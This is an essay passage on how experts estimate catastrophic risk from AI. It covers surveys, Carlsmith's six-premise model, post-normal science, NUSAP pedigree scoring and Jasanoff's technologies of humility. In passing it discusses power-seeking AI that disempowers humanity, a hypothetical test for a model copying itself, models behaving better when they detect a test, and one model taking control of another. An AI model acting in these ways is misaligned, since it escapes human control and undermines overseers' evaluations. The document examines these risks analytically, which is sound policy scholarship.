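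The later figure is fourteen times the researchers' median, but the two are hardly comparable because the attendees had chosen to hear a talk about AI killing everyone, and the speaker, Soares, co-wrote both the book and the survey. The rise in the median also makes the change look bigger than it was, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by only 6 points, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

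The condition itself is reasonable, because someone deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know what would happen without regulation. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 70 percent if companies proceed unimpeded and 10 percent if governments intervene, and gives governments an 80 percent chance of intervening. The overall risk is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%

All three figures reflect the same beliefs. But a government that saw only the 22 percent figure and decided it didn't need to intervene would raise the risk to 70 percent.

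Saeri and colleagues reported that experts' average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 percent when the experts assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues described these efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

Individuals' public statements are harder to compare. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a time limit. Williams's figure matches the Harvard median, but the Harvard question had no deadline and also covered disempowerment.

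*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions, such as how forecasts change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because decision-makers get little use from forecasts that do not show how their decisions would affect the outcome. Choosing the scenarios takes some judgment about who ought to act. For example, a question that varies only what governments do treats AI companies' conduct as fixed, although companies could also slow down on their own.

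### Carlsmith's six premises

Some forecasters show how they reached their estimate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He described the abilities that would make a system dangerous rather than using the term AGI. The system would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand the effects of gaining power over people. He then estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

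| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
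| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only premise 6 is openly a value judgment. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically reach, so the premise requires a view of what makes a future good. Someone more hopeful about the world the AI systems would create might give the premise 50 percent. The overall estimate would then fall from 5.1 to 2.7 percent, even if that person agreed with Carlsmith's probabilities for all the earlier premises. Carlsmith is concerned about people losing power unintentionally, and he allows that sharing power with AI may be right if humanity chooses to.

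The earlier premises also contain choices about what to count. The $1 trillion in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which, at roughly $160 billion, would have passed the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe.

Premises 4 and 5 depend partly on how people respond to danger. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35 percent chance of being false, partly because he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings. Unlike the Harvard estimate, his therefore does not assume unimpeded development. It also relies on a forecast of how governments and companies will react to accidents, a subject on which machine learning specialists have no special knowledge.

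Carlsmith warns that the number of premises can affect the final estimate. People may hesitate to call anything almost certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the estimate. If a forecaster gives every premise a 90 percent probability, the combined probability is 53 percent with six premises and 12 percent with twenty. When judging later premises, people may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier ones have come true. And a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if a premise were false, for instance if people built such systems out of curiosity without a strong incentive.

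Using fewer premises doesn't solve the problem, because a single question can make it easy to overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5 percent, but this is weak confirmation because he had grown used to his original numbers and tried to keep his answers consistent.

When Carlsmith used low and high guesses for the six premises, the resulting estimates ran from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and by May 2022 it had risen above 10 percent. These changes reflect uncertainty rather than a disagreement about values. He also says his estimate may be biased because most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

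More elaborate models have these difficulties too. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the numbers that go into them are often disputed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula that allows for mistakes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

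P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The experts report P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Suppose they put it at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is rather optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other papers have flaws that do not warrant retraction. The formula also applies to claims that a catastrophe is impossible, which set P(X | A) at zero but leave the second half of the formula unchanged.

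The correction matters most for very low or very high estimates. For example, the panel gave a company's new AI model a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If there is a 5 percent chance that the panel's reasoning is flawed, and the risk in that case is 5 percent, the total risk is about 3.5 in 1,000. The correction can raise or lower a moderate estimate such as Carlsmith's 5 percent. With a 20 percent chance of a flaw, the total is 4.2 percent if the risk given flawed reasoning is 1 percent, and 8 percent if that risk is 20 percent.

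The method's weakness is that somebody has to guess P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, and the failed argument doesn't help with that guess. A regulator can ask a second team for an independent estimate, which makes it less likely that every argument is wrong. Inductive risk arises again in deciding how much checking to pay for.

### What researchers expect and what worries them

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in three ways. The median answer to the question about "future AI advances" was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. Adding a 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean to 14.4 percent. The third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent and its mean 19.4 percent. Losing control is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so it should not be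 more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered each version, but the 2022 survey had shown the same pattern, so the wording probably affected the answers.

Wording can change estimates far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a related 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower answers when they saw the odds of other unlikely events first.

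Using the mean instead of the median raises the headline estimate from 5 to 16 percent, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The median shows what a typical respondent thinks, while the mean gives the most worried respondents more influence. If a government set a risk threshold of 10 percent, the choice between the two would decide whether AI development could continue.

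In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately avoided probabilities. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6 percent, other misuse in 9.9 percent, misinformation in 8.8 percent and job losses in 7.1 percent.

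O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate, but it doesn't conflict with the earlier survey. A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. The 2023 respondents held both kinds of opinion. Grace and colleagues asked some of them about various dangers, and 86 percent of that group thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

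The 3.4 percent figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent), and some of those answers may describe outcomes that the 2023 question covered. These categories and existential risk together make up at most 10.4 percent of the answers, about the same as malicious use.

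Each question reflects a view of what matters. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to estimate the probability of extinction and disempowerment, which makes sense if outcomes that bad deserve attention even when they are unlikely. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking such questions assumes researchers have privileged access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of seeing risk. Their own question let researchers raise any subject but asked for only one worry, so a danger that everyone ranked second would not have appeared in the results.

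Beliefs about the future partly explain what people worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 percent of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think so. But the first group was much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting powerful AI does not necessarily make people cautious. Researchers at companies were also more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. Their employers' interests may have influenced them, though people who worry less may also be more willing to take such jobs.

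In November 2026, Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Their answers varied much less than the researchers' had, but this agreement is not independent evidence. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and developers' training choices may also have shaped the answers. A citizen who consulted several chatbots could easily conclude that experts agree about the risk.

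### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on any of these figures. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are guesses. Two of the podcast guests studied by Koçak and colleagues similarly said that a valid probability requires earlier cases and a known mechanism.

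A good track record would not show whose guesses to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone who greatly overstates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many forecasters overstate the risk from AI, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

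Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that are useful across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

They are right that governments should not treat guesses as measurements, and Carlsmith's unstable estimate supports this point. But a regulator still has to grant or refuse a licence, and in doing so acts as if the probability of catastrophe were below or above the level that would justify a refusal, even if the regulator declines to name a probability.

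Replacing numbers with words would not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They take this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently, but without the number, nobody would have noticed how differently they and Khan use the word.

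One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in the essay's claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The reader suggested that policies should be helpful on balance whether the risk is high or negligible. This exposes a problem with Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, which excludes any precaution whose drawbacks outweigh its side benefits, such as a ship's lifeboats.

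Narayanan and Kapoor also make a value judgment when they decide which errors to examine. They discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the risk but set aside reasons they might underestimate it, mainly because they think people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a respectable liberal principle, but someone who thinks companies should have to show that a dangerous product is safe would put the burden on opponents of restrictions.

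Another reader pointed out that the condition in a conditional estimate is harder to define for AI than for climate. Climate scientists can describe a world without climate policy fairly clearly, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable even when no policy requires it, because customers want products that follow instructions. So the Harvard respondents, who had to imagine companies proceeding unimpeded, may have assumed very different amounts of safety work.

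Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on employment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise suggests that governments revise their plans when AI reaches visible milestones, such as completing software projects that take several weeks. Forecasters can at least learn from their mistakes about such milestones. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected.

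### Separating values from uncertainty and bias

Critics of these estimates often fail to distinguish between several problems. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, cite the lack of evidence, the selection of worried forecasters and the limits of legitimate government as reasons to disregard the estimates. These problems need different remedies. Research can reduce uncertainty, and a better choice of experts can reduce bias, but neither can determine whether a comfortable life under permanent AI rule would be a catastrophe, which is a value judgment.

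| Choice | Value judgment | Uncertainty | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | Whether disempowerment or a $100 billion loss is bad enough | Whether smaller harms can add up to a collapse | Experts may concentrate on losses that are easy to quantify |
| What to hold fixed | Whose conduct to treat as open to change | How governments and companies will respond | People may choose the condition that best suits their case |
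| How to build the estimate | How much checking is enough | Whether the premises are true and the reasoning is sound | People may avoid giving any premise a very high probability |
| Whom to ask, and what | Which harms deserve a question | How far expertise in AI helps anyone foresee such events | Worried people may be more likely to answer, and employers may influence opinions |

Clear definitions and conditions solve much of the problem in the first two rows. A briefing for citizens could replace the claim that researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction with a more precise one. It could say that 5 percent was the median answer among AI researchers who replied in 2023, that it covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and that the question had no deadline and no stated assumption about regulation. Better still, experts could give separate figures for extinction, disempowerment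 and a million deaths, each with and without new rules.

Experts can sometimes leave a value judgment out of the calculation. Carlsmith could have stopped after premise 5, reported a 5.4 percent chance that AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and left citizens to decide how bad that would be. The division-of-labour argument holds at that point in the chain.

Some problems remain even when experts state their assumptions clearly. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check forecasters for bias by comparing their forecasts with one, and any figure for the risk if an argument is wrong is still a guess. Clear definitions also provide no information about harms that experts weren't asked about. The Delphi study's severity scale, for example, did not directly include harm to animals or AI systems. Saeri and colleagues did ask about the welfare of AI systems, but the experts had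 trouble fitting it to a scale designed for harm to people. A member of a citizens' assembly who cared about either kind of harm would need a new study with a different definition of harm.

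## What does post-normal science say about experts and the public?

An assembly member who asks for a study that counts harm to animals wants a say in how experts do the research, as well as in what society does with the results. The philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz argued in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) that the public should have that say in some disputes. They were writing about pollution, climate change and hazardous technology, where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent".

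Funtowicz and Ravetz adapted the name "post-normal science" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers solve puzzles by agreed methods without questioning the foundations of their field. Funtowicz and Ravetz thought this work was still necessary but could not settle the disputes that concerned them. For example, a coastal city may have to start moving people inland long before anyone knows how far the sea will rise, and better measurements will not determine which districts it should give up. Funtowicz and Ravetz distinguished these disputes from Weinberg's trans-science, which they thought covered only questions too large or impractical for ordinary research.

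### Uncertainty, stakes and who checks the work

Funtowicz and Ravetz drew a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis shows "systems uncertainties". These are lowest for technical problems, which standard routines such as statistical tests can handle. They are higher for methodological problems, where someone has to judge whether a theory or a source is reliable, and highest for epistemological problems, where the analysis may have left out something essential and nobody can tell. The vertical axis shows "decision stakes", the costs, benefits and values that depend on the decision. These range from one simple purpose to open conflict over what the work is for.

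Core science, which researchers do out of curiosity, is in the corner where uncertainty and stakes are both low. Three zones extend outward from that corner, first applied science, then professional consultancy, and finally post-normal science.

| Kind of work | Uncertainty | Stakes | Who checks its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core science | Technical | No outside interests | Specialists in the same subject |
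| Applied science | Technical | One simple purpose | Specialists and the people who use the results |
| Professional consultancy | Methodological | A client's needs, which may be complex | Other professionals and the client |
| Post-normal science | Epistemological or ethical | Conflicting purposes | Everyone with a stake in the issue |

More people take part in checking the work because specialists can miss faults that matter to others. A laboratory may correctly measure a toxic chemical's average concentration, and that average may be good enough for a regulator but still hide short peaks or harm to an especially sensitive group. In consultancy, cases differ so much that competent people will disagree. Funtowicz and Ravetz would not expect two safety engineers to produce the same analysis of a complicated plant, and a client can ask for a second opinion without insulting the first engineer.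 In the outermost zone, many groups have conflicting aims, and none can approve the work on behalf of the others.

Dealing with inductive risk also takes more judgment outside applied science. A professional has to ask who bears the burden of proof. For instance, a factory's process might count as safe until someone shows it is dangerous, or the reverse. Funtowicz and Ravetz point out that the answer reflects whose harm a society most wants to prevent.

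The diagram covers more disputes than the famous description does. The description lists four conditions, but the diagram places an issue in the outer zone if either uncertainty or stakes are high, and it has no axis for urgency. Suppose scientists understand a vaccine well, but parents and officials disagree about whether to make it compulsory. The description excludes this dispute because the facts are fairly certain. The diagram includes it, which seems to open the safety data to review by everyone involved. The description gives the more sensible result here and fits better with Funtowicz and Ravetz's assurance that they do not contest technical expertise in its accepted areas.

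Issues can also move between zones. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite lead in petrol, where people eventually agreed that the danger to health was unacceptable, although the evidence was not conclusive. As debate clarifies positions and research produces firmer facts, applied science and consultancy can handle more of the issue.

### The extended peer community

In what Funtowicz and Ravetz call an extended peer community, everyone with a stake in an issue helps judge the quality of the science used to decide it. Members review a disputed estimate roughly as referees review a journal article. They may also contribute what Funtowicz and Ravetz call extended facts, such as anecdotes, residents' own surveys, and official information published unofficially.

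In one of Funtowicz and Ravetz's examples, local people were the first to notice a pattern in the vague symptoms of the tick-borne illness later named Lyme disease. Specialists still had to find the cause, but they might have started later without the residents. Another example is AIDS research, in which patients, carers and activists scrutinised the choice of problems and the proposed solutions. Funtowicz and Ravetz admit that this made it harder to run trials in which some patients unknowingly received no treatment. That is a serious loss, since such trials are among the best ways to find out whether a drug works.

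People who live with a hazard may be biased by self-interest and lack theoretical knowledge. Funtowicz and Ravetz reply that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases of their own, which they may not notice.

### Judging the science as well as choosing the goals

Funtowicz and Ravetz say that post-normal science reverses the usual dominance of "hard" facts over "soft" values. Forecasts of sea-level rise are soft because they are so uncertain, while people's values are hard because they determine which sacrifices the public will accept. A government could agree with this and still leave the forecasts entirely to experts, so the reversal alone is compatible with the division-of-labour argument. But the 1993 paper goes on to say that facts and values "cannot be realistically separated" in these cases, which contradicts premise 3 of that argument. Funtowicz and Ravetz want the public to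 help judge whether the forecasts are any good, not just choose goals once the forecasts are in. An online guide by Funtowicz repeats the reversal but omits the stronger claim that facts and values can't be separated.

Funtowicz and Ravetz offer little argument for the stronger claim. They mention that environmental decisions affect future generations and other species, and that no simple rule can weigh a development's benefits to people against the extinction of a species. But this shows only that the value judgments are difficult. Farrell (2010) defends the claim in *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West* with the example of carbon nanotubes, which may speed up early plant growth. Scientists know little about how the tubes behave in living things, so Farrell argues that nobody can judge whether to develop them for farming without also judging how reliable the science is. That is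 true, but under premise 1 a decision already needs both a risk estimate and a value judgment. An expert could report how reliable the science is and leave the decision to others. Douglas's borderline dioxin slides are better evidence of entanglement.

Funtowicz and Ravetz want to involve the public because they expect a wider group of reviewers to improve the science by catching mistakes and bringing in knowledge that specialists lack. They say explicitly that they are not arguing from a general wish for more democracy. If outsiders have nothing to add to the science, this argument gives no reason to include them. The political argument from entanglement would still give one, because it holds that experts should not make value judgments for everyone else.

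### Reporting a number with its pedigree

Before anyone can check an estimate, they need to know how its makers arrived at it. Funtowicz and Ravetz devised a notation for this called NUSAP, after its five parts:

1. **Numeral:** the figure itself.
2. **Unit:** what the figure measures, with a date if that matters.
3. **Spread:** how inexact the figure is, such as "plus or minus 15 percent".
4. **Assessment:** a judgment of its reliability, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic".
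5. **Pedigree:** an evaluation of how people produced it.

The last three parts correspond to the technical, methodological and epistemological levels of uncertainty in the diagram. Guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains how to score pedigree from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria. Its example uses four criteria. "Proxy" refers to how close the thing measured is to what people want to know, and "empirical basis" to whether the figure comes from direct measurement or guesswork. "Method" refers to how well established the procedure is, and "validation" to whether anyone has compared the result with independent evidence.

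van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, applied the notation to an estimate that paint in the Netherlands gave off 52,000 tonnes of solvent vapours and similar compounds in 1998. The spread was plus or minus 15 percent, which suggests a fairly solid figure. The pedigree scores showed that some of the inputs were much weaker than others. Figures for paint imports scored 13 out of a possible 16, but the estimate of how much thinner people add when they paint at home scored only 4. By combining the scores with each input's effect on the total, van der Sluijs and colleagues found that the most troublesome input was an assumption about how much solvent imported paint contained.

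They also developed a set of questions about assumptions, which comes closer to exposing value judgments. The questions include whether other experts and stakeholders would make the same assumption, and whether an analyst with different views or interests would have chosen another. They tried the questions on an estimate of deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone, which contained 24 assumptions. They did not ask the group of experts for a consensus, because they regarded disagreement between experts as part of the uncertainty. But the experts also scored whether stakeholders would agree, while a fuller version of the method would have asked the stakeholders themselves.

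### Does a safety test show that a model is safe to release?

Several writers have described AI as a post-normal problem. Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* called it a perfect example in 2018. In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), Amodio treated AI as a test of how democracies govern under post-normal conditions. Amodio proposed rethinking AI governance on the principles of accepting irreducible uncertainty and using extended peer communities. But "AI" is too broad to place on Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram, which is more useful for a particular question, such as whether a safety test shows that a company can release a model.

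Suppose an evaluator has run the 300 self-copying trials from the earlier example and found no clear attempts and three ambiguous logs. Counting the clear attempts is applied science. Predicting whether the model would behave the same way outside the laboratory takes professional judgment, and two good evaluators might disagree. Deciding whether the model is safe to release belongs in the outer zone, because the tests may have missed the most important danger, and the company, its customers and people who will never use the product may want different things.

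Urgency fits the release of an AI model less well than it fits a city's response to rising seas, because a company chooses its own release date. A regulator with the power to make the company wait could remove some of the urgency, although waiting may be unwise if a less careful rival would release a similar model first. Reviewers who accept the company's deadline without question let the company decide whether the release can wait, which is part of the dispute.

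In NUSAP form, the result might look like this. The pedigree scores are invented, and each is out of 4.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 0 clear attempts and 3 ambiguous ones |
| Unit | Attempts by one version of the model to copy itself, in 300 trials in a test environment |
| Spread | The true rate could be as high as 1 percent if no ambiguous log counts as an attempt, or 2.6 percent if all three do (95 percent upper limits) |
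| Assessment | Probably optimistic, because the model may behave better if it can tell that it is in a test |
| Pedigree | Proxy 1, empirical basis 3, method 2, validation 0 |

The total pedigree score is 6 out of 16. If 3,000 trials produced no attempts, the upper limit would fall to 0.1 percent and the score for empirical basis might rise to 4. The total would still be only 7, because more trials of the same kind do not show whether the test predicts behaviour in the real world. A press release that reported only the 0.1 percent would give citizens far too much confidence.

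The notation does not remove value judgments. Adding the four scores gives each criterion equal weight, as in the Denver bullet study. Someone who thinks validation matters most would rate this test lower. The table also has no entry for "safe to release", which remains a value judgment.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar way to report AI risks. An assessor who cannot justify a single probability can give a range, such as 25 to 50 percent, which runs from the chance of two heads in two coin flips to the chance of heads in one. The assessor then rates the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. If the rating is weak, decision-makers may need to gather more data before going ahead. Careful work on a poorly understood danger should often produce a weak rating, so the rating does not mean that the assessor did a bad job.

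### Who could check an AI safety test?

People who live near a polluting factory can smell the air and see which of their neighbours fall ill. Some harms from AI also have victims and witnesses. Teachers know how pupils use chatbots, and people who have lost money to a cloned voice know how the fraud worked. They could tell an evaluator whether a test for such harms resembles real life. But nobody has experienced a model copying itself and escaping human control, so no group has the kind of first-hand knowledge that made the residents in the Lyme disease case so useful.

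Some people with other kinds of expertise know about parts of the danger, even if they don't know how to train a model. A network administrator may know that companies leave old passwords active for years, and so doubt a test that assumes good security. The staff of a power station could say how long they would take to notice false instructions and what they would do next. Accident investigators know how organisations come to ignore warnings.

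Employees of AI companies could provide extended facts, which include official information published unofficially. A leaked memo showing that a company had dropped an unfavourable test would be one example, and outside reviewers could hardly do without it. Funtowicz and Ravetz observed that the business or agency that pays for applied research often owns the results, and that disputes over secrecy can turn a seemingly simple scientific problem into a political one. They counted investigative journalists, lawyers and pressure groups among the extended peers in such disputes.

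Including citizens chosen by lot is harder to justify on these grounds. Kovacic and Funtowicz, in *Post-Normal Science*, describe extended peers as ordinary people who bring knowledge from experience and from their own circumstances, and most citizens have no such knowledge of self-copying models. They could still ask why the evaluator chose this danger over others, what would have counted as a failure, and who should bear the burden of proof. These questions are useful but mainly concern the purpose of the test. For unprecedented disasters, the case for including ordinary citizens therefore rests more on the political argument than on Funtowicz and Ravetz's claim that wider review improves the science.

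### Objections to the approach

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) doubts that "post-normal science" is a good name. She suggests that if scientific conclusions are so mixed up with social and moral considerations, one might as well call them "socially-relevant knowledge". David Wojick, commenting on Funtowicz's online guide, thought the name sounded like a claim that this kind of science should replace normal science. Funtowicz replied that post-normal science does not aspire to become a new normal, and the 1993 paper likewise calls it a complement to traditional science.

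Jasanoff's doubt concerns the purpose of the wider review as well as its label. She reads Funtowicz and Ravetz as wanting accountability, whereas they describe their aim as assuring quality. A review could achieve one without the other. For example, citizens might make a company answer publicly for its safety test without improving the test. Funtowicz's later account of quality brings the two aims closer together. In a 2025 talk summarised by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, or ECDC (2025), he described a shift from pursuing absolute truth to seeking fitness for purpose, which experts and extended peers work out together. By that standard, the self-copying test might be good enough for comparing two models but not for deciding whether to release one, and people outside the laboratory can help to say which purpose matters.

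A more serious worry is that wider review will lower standards or let in partisans. Jasanoff quotes a reply from Michael Gibbons and colleagues, who accept that good science becomes harder to identify when more people judge it, but deny that it must become worse. Their logic is correct, but it doesn't ensure that standards will hold. Jasanoff also reports research showing that openness can inflame a controversy, as each side picks apart the other's position. In 1998, for example, Senator Richard Shelby added a clause to an American spending bill that required public access to data from publicly funded research. His immediate aim was to obtain the data behind a Harvard study that the government had used to justify strict limits on fine particles in the air. Review of AI safety tests could similarly favour whoever can pay the most analysts, which would often be the companies.

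Funtowicz and Ravetz asked whether an extended peer community should include people who treat scientists as hired guns or ignore any evidence against their own side. They answered that traditional science has always had members like this, and that a shared commitment to integrity has kept up its standards. But a company, a campaign group and a frightened resident may share no such commitment, and Funtowicz and Ravetz left the question of how to maintain quality to future work. Requiring every reviewer to disclose funding and publish their reasons would help a little.

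The comparison with ordinary peer review also assumes that experts already check one another properly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) finds that AI research relies on light, informal review and gives little reward for repeating experiments or publishing sharp criticism. Researchers put error bars on convenient measures but rarely quantify their uncertainty about the model or the data. The paper recommends that safety researchers register their methods in advance, have separate teams attack every result, and pay bounties for replications. These reforms would strengthen review by specialists without bringing in the public. They would also help outsiders who joined later, since a network administrator can do little with a test whose methods and data are secret.

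Other critics have accused post-normal science of disguising a political preference for participation as a description of how science works. Farrell replies that the description came first. Once a technical question becomes politically important, Farrell argues, outsiders will criticise the science whether or not anyone invites them, so the choice is how to manage their criticism. This is persuasive as a practical point, since journalists and campaigners already argue about AI safety tests, but it does not follow that they should have a formal role in judging the tests. A government that expects criticism could publish the evidence and let people argue.

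Finally, post-normal science has no rule for settling disagreements. Farrell says the early papers never claimed to offer one, and sees the approach as a way to understand such disputes. Kovacic and Funtowicz add that differences of power and old grievances can divide an extended peer community. It may never reach a consensus, they say, and some problems call for repeated compromises. They deny that this amounts to relativism, because accepting several legitimate perspectives does not mean giving up the idea of truth. Wojick pointed out that NUSAP will not end the argument either, since people who oppose a policy tend to dispute how uncertain the evidence is.

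If the reviewers of the self-copying test still disagree when the company wants to release its model, the regulator must still decide whether to allow it. A legislature could decide in advance that the company must prove that the model is safe enough to release, so that unresolved doubts about a test count against release, or that the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous. Citizens could choose between these rules without examining the test logs.

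## What are "technologies of humility"?

"Technologies of humility" are methods, or preferably institutional habits of thought, for dealing with what people do not know and cannot control. Sheila Jasanoff, who trained as an environmental lawyer and studies science and technology policy at Harvard, proposed them in a 2003 paper. She thinks governments rely too heavily on methods of prediction that cover too little, and she meant the technologies to make up for this. In AI policy, a legislature that makes a company prove its model safe must still say which dangers the proof has to cover.

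### The technologies of hubris

Jasanoff calls the existing methods "technologies of hubris". They include risk assessment, climate modelling and cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses, usually in money. Governments use them to predict and manage harm even when the harm is very uncertain. She finds three faults in these methods.

One problem is that analysts concentrate on what they already know. A well-defined danger in the near future gets more attention than a vague one decades away, and a technically impressive analysis can seem to cover every risk when it doesn't. Companies often do the safety studies themselves, and regulators can only demand information they think to ask for. Regulators discovered how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals only after disasters involving substances such as dioxin. An AI company that tested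 its model only for the dangers on an official list could leave similar gaps.

These methods also close off political debate. Experts present their results as objective, which hides the judgments in them, and people who cannot phrase an objection in the experts' terms struggle to be heard. Experts also decide where objective analysis ends and politics begins, which is a problem for the division-of-labour argument because it has citizens take over at that line. If the panel in the earlier example treats its decision to count only deaths as a technical one, citizens may never get to debate it. In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff (2020) sides with entanglement by describing public facts as "shot through with values", starting with the choice of which realities matter to politics.

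The third fault is that experts have trouble taking in challenges from outside their assumptions. Toxicologists have greatly refined their tests, but Jasanoff points out that they still test as if people encountered one chemical at a time. People ordinarily encounter many, and some do more harm together than separately, which more precise tests of single chemicals will never reveal. Even disasters may not change the assumptions. After an American-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a gas that killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry improved its internal accounting and risk communication but developed no method for assessing the danger of moving a technology into a very different industrial culture.

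A regulator who licenses AI models one at a time could repeat the toxicologists' mistake. Suppose twenty companies each apply to train a model, and the regulator estimates that each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. But if one model could take control of another, the danger might be greater, and tests of each model on its own would not show it.

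Jasanoff offers the technologies of humility as a complement to prediction. The panel would still estimate the chance of disaster, but it would also have to examine what the estimate leaves out.

### Four questions for a panel on frontier AI

Jasanoff organises this examination around four focal points, each with a question she thinks people should ask about almost any project that would change society. The last column of the table applies these questions to the company that wants to train a stronger model to speed up medical research.

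| Focal point | Jasanoff's question | What a panel on frontier AI might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | What is the purpose? | What do we want this model for, and is there a safer way to get it? |
| Vulnerability | Who will be hurt? | Who would suffer most in a disaster, and what would help them cope? |
| Distribution | Who benefits? | Who will get the medicines and the profits, and do the same people bear the risk? |
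| Learning | How can we know? | If something goes wrong, who will work out why, and whose explanation will count? |

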